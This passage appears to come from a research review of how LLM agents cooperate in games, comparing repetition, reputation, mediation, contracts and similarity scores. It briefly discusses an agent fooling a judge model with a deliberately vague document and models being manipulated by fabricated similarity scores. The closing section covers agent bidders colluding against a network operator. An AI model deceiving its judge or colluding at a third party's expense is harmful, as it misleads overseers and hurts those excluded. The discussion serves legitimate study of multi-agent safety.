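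That high rate of agreement comes from nine short documents that state their rules openly, so it is little evidence of how well the judge would read documents written to mislead it. DupocBot is safe against any program, provided its axioms are true and it sees the code that will actually run, while Mirror's safety depends on how accurately the judge reads the other player's document. If Bill wrote a document vague enough for the judge to find it generous when he was the recipient and selfish when he was the dictator, he would get 7.55 against Mirror and leave Rose with 3.43.

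## Which approaches produce cooperation among AI agents?

Handwritten programs are of little use for comparing approaches to cooperation, because a program written for one approach usually can't be used with another. Tit-for-tat has no procedure for signing contracts, for example, and FairBot has none for checking a stranger's record. A language model can play under almost any rules described to it in words. Tewolde and colleagues therefore used language models to test several cooperation mechanisms with the same players and the same games, which they believe nobody had done before.

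The six players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the smaller model Qwen3-30B, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which played both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Every prompt told the model to maximise its own points. The models met in every possible combination three times and made more than 50,000 decisions.

They played four games, including the cap game. In the pricing game, two sellers choose whole-number prices from 2 to 5. In the third game, three players can contribute to a common pot that grows by half. In the last, a trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, but if one invests and the other keeps the returns, the investor gets 0 and the other gets 20.

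Under repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, and the models could see the last three rounds. Under mediation and contracts, each player first proposed a mediator or a contract. The players then voted, and played the game once with the winning proposal on offer. The table shows how much of the possible gain they achieved, first with all six models equally common and then after 1,000 steps of the replicator dynamics:

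| Mechanism | Models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 23% | no figure |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | no figure |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned step by step. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and selection eliminated it. With a mechanism, selection favored the models that cooperated with each other, because they earned more. There are no figures for reputation because players keep changing partners, so no table gives the payoff for each pairing.

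The figures after selection are encouraging, especially for repetition, which doesn't need a mediator or a court. But the replicator dynamics only change how common each of the six models is. The models don't learn, and nobody introduces a new agent designed to exploit the survivors. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to fixed benchmarks in general in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. Such benchmarks don't adapt when an AI system improves, whereas people, institutions and other AI systems do.

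### Why similar guarantees gave such different results

In theory, all these mechanisms can support full cooperation, and the incentives were strong enough. In the repeated cap game, with an 80% chance of another round, grim trigger is worth playing even if the partner has only a one-in-four chance of playing it too. The differences must therefore come mostly from how the models handled each mechanism.

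The gap between contracts and mediation came largely from the two weakest models. Under mediation, the other four achieved between 76% and 87% of the possible gain, while Qwen3-30B achieved 58% and GPT-4o 24%. These two often failed to delegate to the mediator that had won the vote. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the dominant choice but still picked at random, to "stay unpredictable". Mistakes are less likely under a good contract, because it makes cooperating the best action whatever the others do. Once selection had made the weak models rare, mediation did as well as contracts.

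A group also needs only one member who can design a good agreement. In most of the games, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70% to 90% of the time. The proposed contracts made cooperation a dominant choice in 81% of cases in the cap game and 94% in the three-player game. The trust game was harder, with Claude's contracts succeeding 83% of the time and the other models' only 50% to 67%.

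Reputation required much more interpretation. When Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the models' written reasoning, 58% of the reasoning under reputation mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies, an unusually high rate. In the pricing game and the three-player game, all the models except the two versions of Gemini defected in at least half of their first rounds. The models also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet, which gave players little reason to build a good record.

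Adding the records of past partners reduced the models' share of the gain from 32% to 23%, even though this information should make cooperation easier to sustain. In further tests on the cap game, reputation worked better with shorter histories and with a lower chance of another round. A lower chance should weaken the incentive to protect one's record, so the models probably weren't responding much to that incentive.

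In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and use that to decide well. He also cautions that the experiment compared particular versions of each mechanism. Proposing and voting may have helped mediation and contracts by letting the players settle on one agreement in advance. Under reputation, the players had no way to agree on what counts as a good record, and they might do much better if they could vote on a norm first.

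The ranking also leaves out the financial costs that each mechanism imposes. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that such comparisons largely ignore these costs. In the cap game, mutual cooperation gives each player only 1 more than mutual defection, so a contract that cost each player more than 1 to enforce would leave them worse off.

Some evidence suggests that mediation also works in richer settings. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with a marketplace of 18 agents, where a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than costly sanctions or a court that checked complaints against a public ledger. It also describes an experiment in which agents could join an institution that punished free riders. Reasoning models often stayed out and contributed nothing, while some models without reasoning joined and cooperated.

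### Telling models how alike they are

Kundu and colleagues used the same general set-up to test an idea from formal decision theory, that players may cooperate if they know they make decisions in similar ways. Nine models played the one-shot cap game after reading how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The prompt defined this as how similarly the two players reason and reach conclusions about the same problem. An earlier draft of the prompt said only that the players were similar, which the models interpreted in at least three incompatible ways.

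Six of the models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but fell back to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

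The cooperating models' written reasoning consistently mentioned maximising their own payoff and rarely mentioned the players' total payoff. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning. At a score of 100%, GPT-5.4 mini also started from the premise that both players reason the same way, but it concluded that both would defect because defecting is dominant. Binmore makes a similar argument about twins. At 80%, Claude Haiku used both arguments. In one run it calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, which assumes that a partner who doesn't match will do the opposite. In another it applied the dominance argument and defected.

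The models responded to changes in the payoffs roughly as similarity equilibrium implies. In the cap game, its threshold for cooperation is a score of 50%. When Kundu and colleagues made cooperation more valuable to the other player, which lowers the threshold to 20% or 10%, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma came close to full cooperation at scores between 10% and 30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 doesn't change the threshold, and it had little effect on the models. Gemini's switch from defection to cooperation also became sharper with more reasoning, as it should under the theory.

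Ordinary Nash equilibrium predicts defection in all of these cases, so the formal model describes behavior that the standard one misses. However, Kundu and colleagues designed the formal model to capture reasoning they had already observed in these experiments, so its fit is less impressive than a successful prediction would be. The model also doesn't explain the behavior of GPT-5.4 mini or Claude Haiku.

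Small changes to the set-up could undo the cooperation. When the prompt gave the players' percentage difference instead of their percentage similarity, Claude Haiku always defected, and Gemma cooperated only if the difference was 0%. In the three-player game, the theoretical threshold is again 50%, but only Gemini cooperated at high rates. DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated at most 42% of the time, even at a similarity score of 100%.

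A low score could also be dangerous. In Chicken, Gemma always drove straight ahead when the score was 0%, on the reasoning that a completely different opponent would not make the same choice, so they could not crash. Two copies of Gemma given this score would crash every time.

### Where the score comes from

In these first experiments, the researchers made up the scores. They told five of the models that a score came from a particular test, such as one on moral dilemmas, expert knowledge, personality, or everyday interests like driving a bus. The prompt asked the models to think hard about how relevant the test was, but the choice of test made little difference.

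Two of the tests were controls whose scores contained no information about the players. An outside process tossed coins or rolled dice for each player, and the score was the share of results that matched. The prompt explained this, yet Gemini and Claude Haiku still cooperated when the score was high. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the score as noise, though they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it reached 100%. A fabricated score could therefore lead such models to cooperate.

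Kundu and colleagues also calculated real scores, using 150 questions from each of four tests. One method was to count how often two models gave the same answer. The other was to show a model the other's answers, explanations or both, and ask how similar they were. The models then played the cap game with these scores and achieved the following shares of the possible gain:

| Test | Scores from matching answers | Scores the models judged themselves |
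|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge | 2% | 41% to 62% |
| Newcomb-like problems | 43% | 55% to 71% |
| Personality | 71% | 40% to 80% |
| Moral dilemmas | 73% | 67% to 73% |

Scores based on matching answers produced cooperation rates of up to about 72%, just above mediation in the earlier comparison. When the models judged the scores themselves, cooperation ranged from below the rate for repetition to level with contracts. Surprisingly, when scores came from matching answers, a decision theory test supported less cooperation than a personality test, and how high the score was mattered more than how relevant it was.

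Kundu and colleagues call this comparison rough, and it is probably biased in favor of similarity. They used different, slightly newer models and tested only the cap game, whereas the earlier figures are averages over four games. The models in the earlier experiment did best in the cap game, so those averages understate how well the four mechanisms work in that game. The three-player results also suggest that similarity would score lower across a wider set of games.

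Another weakness is that a model can score as similar to others and still defect. GPT-5.4 mini ignored similarity and defected, though its similarity scores with the other models were all at least 62%, except for matching answers on expert knowledge. Suppose it always defects, the other four always cooperate, and all five are equally common. The group then achieves 80% of the possible gain, but GPT-5.4 mini gets an average payoff of 2.6 while the others get 1.6. It would spread under selection, as an impostor with a fake score would, because defecting in the game doesn't lower its similarity score. Contracts and mediation avoid this problem because their terms depend on what a player does in the game.

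### Do other experiments agree?

*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, by Za, Panos and Čuhel, studied over 200,000 decisions by seven models. When the other player's choices matched theirs, the models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves. This suggests that their cooperation depends on correlation between choices, not shared identity. It may also explain why models in the earlier *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) changed their contributions to a common pot when they learned they were playing against copies of themselves. But Za and colleagues also found large differences between model families, which sometimes responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational.

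In 2026, Meulemans and colleagues reported cooperation among agents that could infer their similarity from a history of play. This is compatible with the finding that modern models defect without a mechanism, because the models in the one-shot baseline had no information about their partners. For agents that can infer similarity, Meulemans and colleagues propose replacing Nash equilibrium with an "embedded equilibrium" based on that inference. The one-shot baseline suggests that Nash equilibrium still describes models well when they have no evidence about each other.

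Training can also produce cooperation without a similarity score. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents with varied partners, and the agents learned to cooperate robustly in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

Some results conflict more directly with the finding that reputation, which also involves changing partners, performed poorly. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Most of the models it tested cooperated more than people did, especially with changing partners. Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and a Qwen model cooperated in every round under both conditions. But a player that cooperates in every round isn't responding to repetition or reputation, and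 a defector could exploit it indefinitely.

A cooperation rate may not reflect any strategy. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that three older models without reasoning cooperated only about 60% of the time in a game where cooperating is the best choice whatever the other player does. According to *More at Stake* (2026), cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma also depends on the language of the prompt and the size of the payoffs. When no payoff was above 1, all five models tested cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. Kundu and colleagues found no effect of payoff size when they scaled payoffs up, but they didn't try very small payoffs.

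None of these experiments tests the most capable models of late 2026, and none measures program games on the same scale as contracts and mediation.

### Cooperation at someone else's expense

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studied repeated market games, mainly with Google's Gemini Pro. In one game, agents bid for network capacity and each received a share in proportion to its bid. Agents prompted to consider only the current round settled on the Nash equilibrium. Those prompted to maximise their total payoff over many rounds changed their bids slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started.

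Two agents did reach the best joint outcome after a third kind of prompt. It explained that they would both gain by lowering their bids together, and advised them to signal with a low bid, match a partner who did the same, and punish one who didn't. This is close to tit-for-tat, so the experiment mainly shows that the models can carry out a cooperative strategy when given one. With more agents, the prompt worked only if they could see each other's bids. When they could see only the total, they couldn't tell who hadn't lowered their bids, and they didn't fully cooperate.

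The bidders' gains came from the network operator. Suppose two agents each value the full capacity at 2. In the Nash equilibrium, each bids 0.5, gets half the capacity, and gains 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but gains 0.9, while the operator's revenue falls from 1 to 0.2. The lower bids create no extra value, so the bidders' cooperation is collusion against the operator. Tewolde warns that the mechanisms in the main comparison could also help agents collude in this way, and argues that future tests should record who benefits and who loses.
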